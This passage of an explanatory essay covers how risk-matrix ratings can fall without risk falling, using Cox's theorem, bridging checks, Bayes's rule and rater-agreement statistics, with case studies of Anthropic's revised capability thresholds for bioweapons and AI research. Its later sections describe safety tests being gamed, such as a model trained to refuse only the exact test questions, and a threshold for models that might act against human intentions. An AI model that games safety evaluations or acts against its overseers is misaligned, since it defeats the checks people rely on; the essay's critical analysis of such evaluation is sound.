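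Even the direction of the numbering can change the result. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014) reviewed 30 oil and gas papers that recommended matrices as good practice. According to JPT's summary of their work, *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, 25 of the papers gave higher numbers to worse levels and five gave lower numbers. The table uses one of their examples, in which a drilling crew wants to know which of three accidents to deal with first. Each scale has six levels, so a level numbered 5 in one direction is 2 in the other.

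| Accident | Probability | Loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first priority) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Loss of control of the well | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

The blowout moves from last place to first, although the probabilities, losses and borders between levels stay the same. Thomas and colleagues also found that small changes to the borders could greatly change the ranking.

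### What Cox proved about risk matrices

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the best-known critique of matrices, Cox studied what happens when a matrix replaces a numerical risk, which he took to be probability or frequency multiplied by severity. He concluded that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

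A risk can change greatly without changing level, partly because of what Cox called range compression, meaning that a matrix gives the same rating to risks of very different sizes. In their study of infections from donated blood, Vatanpour and colleagues found that "low" covered a thousandfold range, from 0.003 to 3 in their units. The top level can be even wider because it often has no upper limit. Thomas and colleagues point out that the drilling matrix puts a loss of $20 million in the same level as one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout. A company that cut the loss from its worst possible accident 2,000-fold, from $50 billion to $25 million, would still have to rate it "catastrophic".

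Matrices can also reverse the order of two risks. Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency level, but an ounce counts as negligible and ten pounds as marginal or worse, so the matrix rates the small spills "medium" and the large one "high". In a week, the small spills add up to 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the large spill. A repair that replaced the large weekly spill with the frequent small ones would therefore lower the rating but increase the pollution.

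Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the geometry behind such reversals. On a plot of probability against severity, risks of equal size lie on a downward-sloping curve. The curve for a risk of 0.2, for example, passes through (0.4, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.4). The borders of a matrix's cells are horizontal and vertical, so they cannot follow the curve, and it cuts through cells. Where it crosses from one cell into a higher-rated neighbour, some risks in the lower-rated cell lie above the curve and are therefore larger than some risks in the higher-rated cell, which lie below it. No way of labelling the cells can avoid this completely.

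Cox therefore set a weaker requirement, which he called weak consistency, that every risk in the top category be larger than every risk in the bottom one. He also required that a small increase in probability and severity not move a risk from the bottom category to the top, and that risks of equal size get the same rating as far as possible. From these conditions he proved that, on scales that start at zero, every cell in the lowest row and the lowest column must have the bottom rating, and no cell in the second-lowest row or column can have the top rating. For a matrix with three ratings and three or four levels on each side, only one pattern of ratings meets all the conditions.

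Few organisations seem to follow these rules. Every one of the 30 papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed broke at least one of them. In their example, a 5% chance of losing $250 million falls in a yellow cell and a 45% chance of losing $25 million falls in a red one. The expected losses are $12.5 million and $11.25 million, so the yellow risk is larger. They found this structure in eight of the papers. In those matrices yellow means medium risk, whereas Cox regarded it mainly as a buffer between the green and red regions.

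Reversals are most frequent when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe harms tend to be rarer. Vatanpour and colleagues describe Cox's example, in which frequency equals a constant minus severity and the matrix divides each scale into low and high. Suppose the constant is 0.75 and the border is at 0.5 on both scales. A harm with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15, so its risk is 0.09, but the matrix rates it "medium" because its severity is high. A harm with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35, so its risk is 0.14, but the matrix rates it "low". Every such pair is reversed, because all the "medium" risks are below 0.125 and all the "low" ones are above it. Using this matrix to pick the larger of a "medium" and a "low" risk would therefore always give the wrong answer, which is worse than choosing at random.

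Negative correlation is probably common, since organisations have usually dealt with the hazards that were both frequent and severe. But Vatanpour and colleagues found less trouble in practice than this example might suggest. In their Canadian data on twelve infections, frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, yet every infection their matrix rated "medium" had a higher risk than every one it rated "low". They got a reversal only by adding four hypothetical infections, generated from an equation fitted to the data. Two of these were rated "medium" with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus rated "low" had a risk of 10 by the same equation. This was an easy test, because none of the twelve infections was rated above "medium" and the researchers assigned the severity numbers themselves.

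A revised rating can move in the opposite direction to the risk only if likelihood and severity change in opposite directions. If a mitigation makes the same harm less likely and no worse, the risk has fallen, even if the matrix is badly designed. Readers should be more careful when a mitigation lowers one but raises the other, such as replacing many small systems with one very reliable system whose failure would affect everyone.

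*Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (Hubbard and Evans, 2010) argues more broadly against scoring risks by judgement, including the scores used in matrices. One of Hubbard's findings suggests that range compression is worse in practice than in theory. He found that 75% of responses on a five-point scale were either 3 or 4, according to *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009). The figure would be 40% if people used all five levels equally. Most assessors were in effect using a two-level scale, which gives very different risks the same rating and makes the border between 3 and 4 very important.

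### The case for keeping matrices

People who defend matrices mostly value them for discussion and presentation. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, considers them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for showing complex data concisely, though he accepts the limitations Cox described. Vatanpour and colleagues also want to keep them. They think filling in a matrix can make staff consider what might go wrong and how well they have prepared for it, provided the result informs the decision and doesn't replace it. Even Thomas and colleagues concede that a matrix may be better than nothing, because any method that gets people to discuss risks is helpful.

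When Bratvold presented the drilling research, some practitioners told him that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, he replied that using them meant "we are having the wrong conversation". This seems too harsh for a first meeting, when participants may not have listed the hazards yet. It is fairer once they start comparing colours, because they may then argue about whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 instead of finding out what would cause an accident.

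A second defence is that matrices help screen out minor risks so that people can concentrate on major ones. This answers part of Cox's criticism, because screening only requires a matrix to separate the extremes, and a weakly consistent matrix does so. Cox replied, in a passage Wolters Kluwer quotes, that matrices can be very useful when probability and severity are positively correlated but worse than useless when the correlation is negative. The defence therefore holds only for some sets of risks, and an organisation needs some data to know whether its own risks are among them.

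Neither defence covers the use of a matrix to show that a mitigation worked. Pickering's *Risk matrices* lists this as a common use, alongside ranking risks and justifying proposals. Wide levels are tolerable when a team is screening hazards, because it only has to decide what to examine further, but they hide how much a risk has fallen, which a team needs to know if it claims a reduction. On a weakly consistent matrix, a fall from the top category to the bottom one shows that the risk became smaller, if the assessor placed it correctly both times. A fall to the neighbouring category shows this only if neither likelihood nor severity rose.

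Some critics have tried to improve matrices instead of replacing them. Levine, whose work Vatanpour and colleagues summarise, recommended logarithmic levels as a remedy for range compression. These make the possible reduction easy to calculate, as the formula above does, but risk can still fall by up to a factor of ten within a tenfold level without changing the rating. Krisper would replace matrices by having assessors estimate a range for each quantity. An estimate of 0.0005 to 0.005 spans "low" and "medium" on the scale used earlier, and an official who has to choose one of those labels loses that information.

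### Levels without numerical boundaries

Many risk scales have no numbers, so there is no w to put into the formula. If an assessor privately keeps the same borders, a lower label on a single scale still implies some reduction, but it could be of any size. If the borders move, the risk may have grown even though its label is lower. Suppose an assessor's unspoken border between "low" and "medium" is an annual probability of 0.002 one year and 0.005 the next. A risk that grows from 0.003 to 0.004 would go from "medium" to "low".

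Written descriptions only partly prevent this. In the carmakers' method, one level of exposure covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. Krisper asks which level should cover a situation that occurs six times a year. Engineers may rate exposure by how often a situation occurs or by its share of driving time, and switching between the two can change the level even though the car and the roads are the same. People also interpret ordinary words for probability differently. Wolters Kluwer cites a study by Budescu, Broomell and Por in which people took "very likely" to mean anything from 43% to 99%.

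Without numbers, nobody can check a matrix for reversals either. The Australian matrix breaks Cox's rules in several cells, for instance by rating an unlikely but severe harm as "high". Whether this causes reversals depends on the sizes of the severity levels, which the agency describes only in words. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100 in five equal steps, and risk is probability times severity. A 5% chance of a severe harm of size 81 is then rated "high" with a risk of about 4, while a 60% chance of an insignificant harm of size 19 is rated "low" with a risk of about 11. If each severity level is instead ten times as bad as the one before, every "high" risk is larger than every "low" one. The agency's descriptions, from "glitches with no real harm" to "widespread, profound harm", fit large steps better, so the matrix probably separates "high" risks from "low" ones. "Medium" risks could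 still be larger than some "high" ones or smaller than some "low" ones.

An assessor without a numerical model of a risk can often still give rough limits. Readers can ask for the highest and lowest probabilities that would have received the same rating, and for the smallest improvement that would have changed it. If an assessor who lowered a rating can answer neither question, readers learn that the assessor believes the risk fell, but not by how much.

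## Separating a fall in risk from other reasons for a lower rating

An organisation can lower a rating for reasons unrelated to the danger. Most of these reasons leave evidence in its publications, which a reader can check before attributing the lower rating to a mitigation.

### Rival explanations

| Explanation | What happened | Traces in the documents |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | The organisation learned more about a risk that had not changed | New tests or corrected results that apply equally to the old system |
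| Redefined levels | The same risk now gets a different label | A new version of the policy between the two ratings, with different wording or borders |
| Narrowed scope | The second rating leaves out some users, uses or threat models | Shorter lists and new exclusions, often in footnotes |
| Different raters | The second assessor is more lenient | Other names, another team or a new contractor, with little new evidence |
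| Noise | The same assessor might choose either label on different days | A borderline case and no clear reason for the change |
| Pressure to release | Somebody needed the lower label | A rating just low enough to permit release, shortly before a launch or after several attempts |

Suppose a department rates its chatbot "high" risk because it gave many wrong answers in a trial, then discovers that the testers had marked the answers against an outdated copy of the rules. The department can properly lower the rating, but claimants are no safer as a result. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a correction of this kind in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. After finding errors in its testing tools, it published slightly revised scores for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had not itself changed.

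New evidence can also change the rating of a past risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic found that its filters had not covered certain contractors for eleven months and raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". The corrected rating is the right baseline for judging whether risk has changed since February, because comparing a new "low" with the original "very low" would suggest an increase that may never have happened.

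Organisations often narrow a standard's scope in small print. Anthropic (2026) lists the changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks from its models. In May 2025, the company amended a footnote so that the security part of ASL-3, a stricter set of protections, no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The change made the standard easier to meet, though no safeguard had improved.

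Different raters and noise are harder to spot, because organisations seldom publish who chose a label or how close the decision was. An exception is Anthropic, which asked one of its own models to review its latest risk assessment and published the review in August 2026. The Next Web reports that the review described the decision to raise one rating as contested, with senior people arguing on both sides. A slightly different group might have chosen the other label on the same evidence. A first rating can also be unusually high by chance, in which case the second will probably be lower. This effect is called regression to the mean.

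A rating depends more on who assigns it when tests no longer settle what it should be. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### The bridging check

Where the definitions have changed, a reader can separate the effect of the new definitions from the effect of the mitigation by rating the old system on the new scale and the new system on the old scale. With the two published ratings, this gives four ratings. The same people should assign all four using the same evidence, so that only the system and the scale differ.

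Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort referrals, and there is a 15% chance that within a year a patient suffers lasting damage because the system marked an urgent case as routine. On the hospital's scale, "medium" runs from 1% to 10% and "high" covers everything above 10%, so the system is rated "high". The hospital then adopts a new scale, on which "medium" runs from 2% to 20%. It also has nurses check a sample of referrals, which cuts the chance to 12%, and announces that the rating is now "medium".

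| | Old scale ("high" above 10%) | New scale ("high" above 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, without nurses (15%) | High (published) | Medium |
| New system, with nurses (12%) | High | Medium (published) |

The new definitions alone move the old system from "high" to "medium". The nurses reduced the risk by a fifth, but they explain none of the fall in the rating, because the label on either scale is the same with or without them.

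With other numbers the check can come out differently. When an organisation has published a fall from "high" to "medium", there are four possible results:

| Old system on the new scale | New system on the old scale | What explains the fall in the rating |
|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | The change to the system |
| Medium | High | The new definitions |
| Medium | Medium | Either would have been enough |
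| High | High | Only the two together |

If the nurses had cut the chance to 5%, the new system would have been "medium" on both scales, and either the lower chance or the new scale would have been enough to lower the rating. If they had cut it to 12% and the new border were 14%, lowering the rating would have taken both.

The same method works for a change of scope. An assessor can rate both systems twice, once with the excluded users or threats included and once without them. Organisations can do this with little extra work because they already have the evidence. Outsiders often lack the probabilities, but they can compare what an organisation reports about its new system with the old wording.

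### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic built its policy on if-then commitments, in which crossing a capability threshold triggers stricter safeguards. Each threshold works like a two-level scale, "not crossed" and "crossed", and rewording the threshold can move a model from one level to the other.

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in several ways. Two days later, it printed the old and new versions side by side in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8.

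| | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" people make or obtain the weapons and deploy them | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing new ones |
| Whom it helps | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
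| How much of the work | Not specified | The whole process from design to deployment, where the team would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Size of the catastrophe | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

In its list of policy changes, Anthropic said it revised the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". In the system card, it said the change clarified what it had always meant. It added that its earlier arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one.

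Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI at thezvi, rejected this description in *Claude Opus 4.8*. He said the new threshold was strictly harder to cross and that the change weakened the policy. In his view, a shortage of world-class specialists is only one of many barriers to a biological weapon. He thought a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists, and doubted that a model had to support the whole process to be dangerous. He also wanted Anthropic to name any model that crossed the old threshold but not the new one, though he understood that Opus 4.8 was not one.

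Mowshowitz is right that substituting for an expert is harder than helping one. His word "strictly" goes too far, however, because Anthropic's new threshold also requires a smaller catastrophe. A model that could replace a specialist in making a weapon only about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one.

The company's claim that its old arguments still work covers only half of the bridging check. A model that cannot significantly help a team of experts can hardly replace the specialist they lack, so an older model that stayed below the old threshold should also stay below the new one, leaving aside the change in severity. But a newer model that stays below the new threshold might still exceed the old one, because it could give experts a great deal of help without being able to replace a specialist.

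Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, may be such a model. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It found Mythos 5 weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors. It also thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success".

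The tests behind this judgement gave mixed results. In one exercise, three biologists who specialised in plant disease and three generalists each worked with an expert in language models to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. The teams finished in 16 hours, and the graders estimated that such plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. In another trial, five teams without specialist expertise used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack. They reported moderate to high benefits at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

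Under the old wording, a model that materially improves an expert team's chances looks very much like one that can "significantly help". Mythos 5 would still not meet the old threshold if the resulting weapons could not do far more damage than COVID-19, and Anthropic's findings do not establish whether they could. The Next Web reports that by August Anthropic accepted that its models might significantly increase relevant attackers' abilities without meeting the new threshold.

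Anthropic had also concluded that Mythos 5's predecessor, Mythos Preview, did not cross the threshold as it stood in April. Anthropic considered the risk from Mythos 5 in this area low, but higher than for any previous model. A reader who saw only "not crossed" for both models could miss that increase. Verdicts since May are easier to compare. In September Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 also fell short, using the same wording as for Mythos 5.

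The company changed the threshold only weeks before it published its verdict on a borderline model. The timing is consistent with an attempt to keep the model from crossing it, but also with staff finding the old wording unclear when they tried to apply it, so it justifies a closer look without proving a motive. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that developers must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never write strict ones, but he wants much better reasons when a decision under the rules is pending.

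### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

In April 2026 Anthropic also reworded its threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. In version 3.0 of the policy, it had described AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic said readers found this unclear because it could mean that AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers were getting twice as much done. In version 3.1 the company clarified that it meant the speed of improvement, and said the edit did not significantly change the policy. By August it was describing the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates" because of automated research. Mowshowitz, who quotes this passage, found the new wording harder to follow but acceptable.

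The two meanings can lead to different verdicts on the same model. Suppose AI tools let researchers do twice as much work, but AI systems improve only 40% faster because the researchers still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. The tools have crossed the threshold if it refers to researchers' output, but are well short of it if it refers to the pace of progress. If Anthropic had always meant the pace of progress, the edit changed no verdicts. If anyone applied the other meaning before April, those verdicts used an easier threshold and are not comparable with later ones.

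The chosen meaning is also hard to measure because it requires estimating how fast AI would have improved without AI's help. For Mythos 5, Anthropic relied on two findings. First, the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Second, its score on an index of general ability was above the long-term trend, but by about as much as Mythos Preview's, and the company saw no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI.

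Anthropic moved another threshold in the opposite direction. Version 2.2 of its policy included "AI R&D-4", which a model would cross if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. The company later revised this into a threshold for models that people rely on heavily and give access to sensitive systems, and that could therefore do serious harm if they acted against human intentions. In a footnote to the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic wrote that it believed the revised threshold would include several past models. Those models could therefore go from "not crossed" to "crossed" without changing. The footnote is a partial bridging check because it places old models on the new scale but does not name them.

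### Weakened commitments across the industry

Other developers have changed their rules, like OpenAI, which removed its two lowest levels. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. No company scored above a C+ in the July 2026 edition, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments.

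The index grades companies' practices and does not measure the risk from their models. A company could weaken a promise while improving its safeguards, or keep every promise and release a far more dangerous model. The finding is still useful to someone comparing two ratings from one of these companies, because it gives them more reason to suspect that the definitions changed and to run a bridging check.

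### How far a lowered rating should move a reader

These checks seldom produce certainty, so a reader has to decide how much weight to give a lowered rating. Bayes's rule, a formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, shows how. Let F mean that the risk fell and L mean that the organisation lowered the rating. The probability that the risk fell, given a lowered rating, is

P(F | L) = P(L | F) × P(F) ÷ [P(L | F) × P(F) + P(L | not F) × P(not F)]

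Suppose the reader initially puts P(F) at 50%, and the organisation lowers the rating 60% of the time when the risk has fallen and 30% of the time when it has not. The 60% and 30% are invented figures. Given a lower rating, the formula puts the probability that the risk has fallen at 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.15), or about 67%.

Suppose an organisation revises 200 risk ratings. The risk fell in 100 cases, and the organisation lowered 60 of those ratings. The risk did not fall in the other 100, and the organisation lowered 30 of those. Only 60 of the 90 lowered ratings therefore reflect a real fall in risk. The probability that the risk fell is 67% for a lowered rating, compared with 50% across all 200, so a reader who relies on a lowered rating still has a one-in-three chance of being falsely reassured.

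In the 30 misleading cases, the rating fell for reasons other than a fall in risk. If changed definitions explain 15 of these cases, and a bridging check removes them without removing any correct ones, 60 of the remaining 75 lowered ratings are correct, and belief that risk fell rises to 80%. Independent review can also address other explanations. If it reduces the misleading cases from 30 to 10, 60 of the remaining 70 lowered ratings are correct, and belief rises to 86%.

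Review helps only if it blocks a larger share of misleading revisions than of correct ones. A reviewer who blocked two thirds of all lowered ratings regardless of the evidence would leave 20 correct ones and 10 misleading ones, and a reader's belief that a lowered rating is correct would stay at 67%. Reviewers can better tell the two apart if they see evidence that the public cannot. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, used passages that Anthropic had withheld from its February 2026 risk report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But the review dealt with automated research, so it gives a reader little reason to trust the ratings for biological weapons more.

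In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. The trust had not used this power for the August report, according to The Next Web.

The result also depends on the starting probability. A reader who knows that similar mitigations work only one time in five should start at 20%. The same lowered rating then raises the probability that risk fell to 33%, or to 60% with the independent review. An unchanged rating, without the review, lowers a starting probability of 50% to 40 ÷ (40 + 70), or 36%.

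### When the rating decides release

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. A risk rating becomes a target when an organisation may release a system only if its rating is below a certain level. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with its existing protections if the model was far enough from the capability thresholds. Otherwise it first had to add the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Judging that a model had not crossed a threshold could therefore save the company time and money.

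Repeating an assessment until it gives a lower rating can distort the result even if nobody cheats and every assessor is careful. Suppose a hospital's project team may have its system rated up to three times and stops as soon as it gets a "medium". Each rating has the same chances as before, 60% for a lower label if the risk fell and 30% if it did not, and the ratings are independent. If the risk fell, the chance of at least one "medium" is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If it did not, the chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A "medium" should therefore raise a reader's belief that the risk fell from 50% to only 59%, but outsiders who saw only the final rating would still put it at 67%.

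A team may also concentrate on whatever the assessors test. It could train a model to refuse the exact questions in a test but not similar ones. Mowshowitz raises this concern about Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, arguing that a company is likely to manage whatever it knows it will measure, often in subtle ways.

Finally, the organisation can change the rule. Mowshowitz expects leading developers to modify a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to take precautions with an obviously risky model, even if it technically stays below the threshold. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5 fits the second prediction. The company judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but it still added classifiers that restrict advanced biology in the public version and reserved the full abilities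 for vetted users. In such a case, a reader can learn more about the company's view of the risk from the added safeguards than from its judgement about the threshold.

An organisation can make its ratings more trustworthy by settling the definitions and the number of attempts before anyone sees a result, and by publishing the failed attempts. It can also give the final decision on the rating to someone who gains nothing from the release.

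## Testing whether the raters could detect the change

Honest raters who keep to one rating scale can still lower a rating by accident. If a bathroom scale gives readings two kilograms apart for the same person on the same morning, it can't show that the person has lost one kilogram. An organisation can measure how much its risk ratings vary by having several people rate the same risk, or one person rate it twice, while the system is unchanged.

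### Agreement between raters

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two raters choose the same label. It tends to flatter them, because two people who write "low" most of the time will often agree by luck. Weighted kappa corrects for luck, and it also counts a disagreement between "low" and "high" as worse than one between "low" and "medium". Suppose two officers independently rate the same 100 AI systems:

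| | Second officer: low | Second officer: medium | Second officer: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First officer: low** | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| **First officer: medium** | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| **First officer: high** | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. For each system, square the number of levels by which the officers differ, then take the average. They differ by one level on 40 systems and never by two, so the average is 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40.
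2. Work out the same average for officers who hand out labels at random in the same proportions. Each officer used "low" 40 times, "medium" 40 times and "high" 20 times. By luck they would differ by one level on 48 systems and by two levels on 16, which gives (48 × 1 + 16 × 4) ÷ 100 = 1.12.
3. Divide the actual average by the random one and subtract the result from 1. Kappa is 1 − 0.40 ÷ 1.12, or about 0.64.

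A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Squaring the differences is a common way to weight disagreements, but there are others. If every disagreement counted equally, kappa for the same officers would be 0.38.

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same formula but allows any number of raters and missing ratings. It is also 0.64 here. If one officer is consistently harsher, that lowers alpha more than kappa, because kappa calculates chance agreement from each officer's own mix of labels, while alpha pools all the labels.

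Percent agreement and kappa both depend heavily on which cases the raters saw. Suppose two officers rate 100 systems. They both rate 94 "low" and disagree on the other six, with each officer rating three "medium" and three "low". They agree on 94% of the systems, yet kappa is −0.03, because officers who used "medium" so rarely would agree about as often by chance.

The choice of statistic can therefore change how strong the agreement between raters looks. In *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), eight people from universities and companies assessed security threats to a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents make payments, with each person rating 15 of the 25 threats. Pairs of raters chose the same severity level 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to uneven use of the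 labels, was 0.98. A company that published only the AC2 figure would appear to have shown that its raters agreed almost perfectly, although the interval for alpha is also consistent with much weaker agreement.

These raters had an advantage over the officer in the chatbot example. They answered 21 detailed questions about each threat instead of choosing a severity level themselves, and the researchers calculated the level from the answers.

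Agreement also doesn't prove that the ratings are valid. If two officers trust the same optimistic account of the chatbot's human reviewers, they will agree on "unlikely" and both be wrong. And all of these statistics measure agreement about a risk level at one time, whereas a claimed reduction compares two ratings and so contains the errors of both.

### The smallest detectable change

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when patients fill in a questionnaire before and after treatment. They calculate the smallest detectable change, which is how far a score must move before error alone becomes an unlikely explanation. *Structural and Psychometric Properties of Neck Pain Questionnaires Through Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* gives the two formulas:

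SEM = SD × √(1 − R)

Smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

SD, the standard deviation, measures how widely the scores vary from one risk to another. R is their reliability, from 0 to 1. SEM, the standard error of measurement, is the typical error in one score. The √2 accounts for error in both scores, and the 1.96 is used because about 95% of random errors fall within 1.96 standard deviations.

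Suppose an organisation scores its risks from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of one level and a reliability of 0.6. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is √0.4, or 0.63 levels, and the smallest detectable change is 1.96 × 1.41 × 0.63, or about 1.75 levels. A single rater scores in whole levels, so a fall of one level could be measurement error, and only a fall of two or more exceeds the smallest detectable change. With the same figures, about 13% of unchanged risks would score at least one level lower the second time.

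If four independent raters score each risk, their errors partly cancel, so the SEM of their average is half that of a single rater's score. The smallest detectable change falls to about 0.9 levels. Because the average of four whole numbers moves in steps of a quarter, it would have to fall by a full level for the change to be detectable. The table gives the smallest detectable change in levels for other cases, again with a spread of one level.

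| Reliability of one rater | One rater | Average of 4 raters | Average of 16 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 2.15 | 1.07 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 1.75 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

The formula treats levels as equally spaced, which an ordinal scale does not guarantee, so the results are rough guides. It also assumes that errors are normally distributed and equally large at every level. The columns for several raters also assume that the raters err independently. Four colleagues who discuss the case first, or who all read the same memo from the project team, may be little better than one rater.

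Raters can also drift together, for example by becoming more lenient as they get used to a technology. *Dutch Translation, Cultural Adaption, and Validation of the German Pelvic Floor Questionnaire* includes such systematic differences between two occasions in the measurement error. In the example, the error variance (the square of the SEM) was 0.4. If drift adds 0.1, the threshold rises from 1.75 to 1.96 levels for one rater and from 0.88 to 1.24 for four. The rise is proportionally larger for four raters because averaging doesn't reduce an error they share.

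A fall smaller than the threshold may still be real, but the ratings alone can't establish that. A reader testing only for a fall can replace 1.96 with 1.645. This lowers the single rater's threshold to 1.47 levels, so a one-level fall is still too small to meet it.

Most organisations do not publish R, but they could estimate it with little effort. *Responsiveness and minimum important change of the Pharmacotherapeutic Symptom Evaluation-20–Australian version*, a study of symptoms that medicines cause, calculated reliability from the patients who said they felt about the same as before. A department could likewise have its officers re-rate a few unaltered systems.

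### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high score to fall the next time, matters here because organisations usually add mitigations to the risks with the highest scores. Even if nobody does anything, the expected new score of such a group is

average of all risks + R × (old score − average of all risks)

Suppose the average risk scores 3 and the department picks a group that averaged 4.5. With a reliability of 0.6, the group's expected average when rated again is 3 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 3.9, a drop of 0.6 levels even if the risks haven't changed. A manager who had paid for mitigations in the meantime would naturally credit them with the drop.

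The effect is smaller when scores are more reliable. Averaging the scores of four independent raters raises reliability from 0.6 to about 0.86, and the same group would then score about 4.3 when rated again.

The remedy is to re-rate comparable risks that received no mitigation. "Comparable" includes having scored equally high the first time, since a group with average scores would not be expected to fall. Suppose the results are these:

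| | First score | Second score | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks with the new mitigation | 4.5 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Comparable risks without it | 4.5 | 3.9 | 0.6 |

The best estimate of the mitigation's effect is 0.5 levels, less than half of the apparent fall. Comparing the two groups also removes the effect of more lenient raters or changed definitions, because either should move both groups by about the same amount. But with ten risks in each group, noise alone could easily produce a gap of 0.7 levels. The department would need about 20 in each group to distinguish a gap of 0.5 from noise.

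The unmitigated risks also provide an estimate of how often raters lower a rating when the risk has not fallen, which the earlier calculation with Bayes's rule assumed was 30%. If raters lowered four of 20 unmitigated risks, the estimate is 20%, and the probability that a lowered rating reflects a real fall rises from 67% to 75%.

A department may be unwilling to leave a serious risk unmitigated for a comparison. If it can't mitigate every risk at once, it can choose the order at random and re-rate all the risks before mitigating the second half. If it has only one serious risk, it can rate that risk twice before acting, using the first score to decide whether to act and the second as the baseline. In the example, the baseline would be about 3.9, and the first 0.6 levels of the drop would not count as an effect of the mitigation.

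### Words for probability

People often pass assessments to one another in words, which adds another source of error. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to prevent this with a table of definitions. For example, "unlikely" means a probability below 33%, and "very likely" means a probability above 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested whether the public understands these words as the IPCC intends, using 25 samples of people in 24 countries. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and, according to Budescu (2016), gave almost 11,000 valid responses.

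People took "very likely" to mean something less probable than the IPCC intended, and "very unlikely" to mean something more probable. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that people on average took "very unlikely" to mean a 41% probability, although the IPCC means less than 10%.

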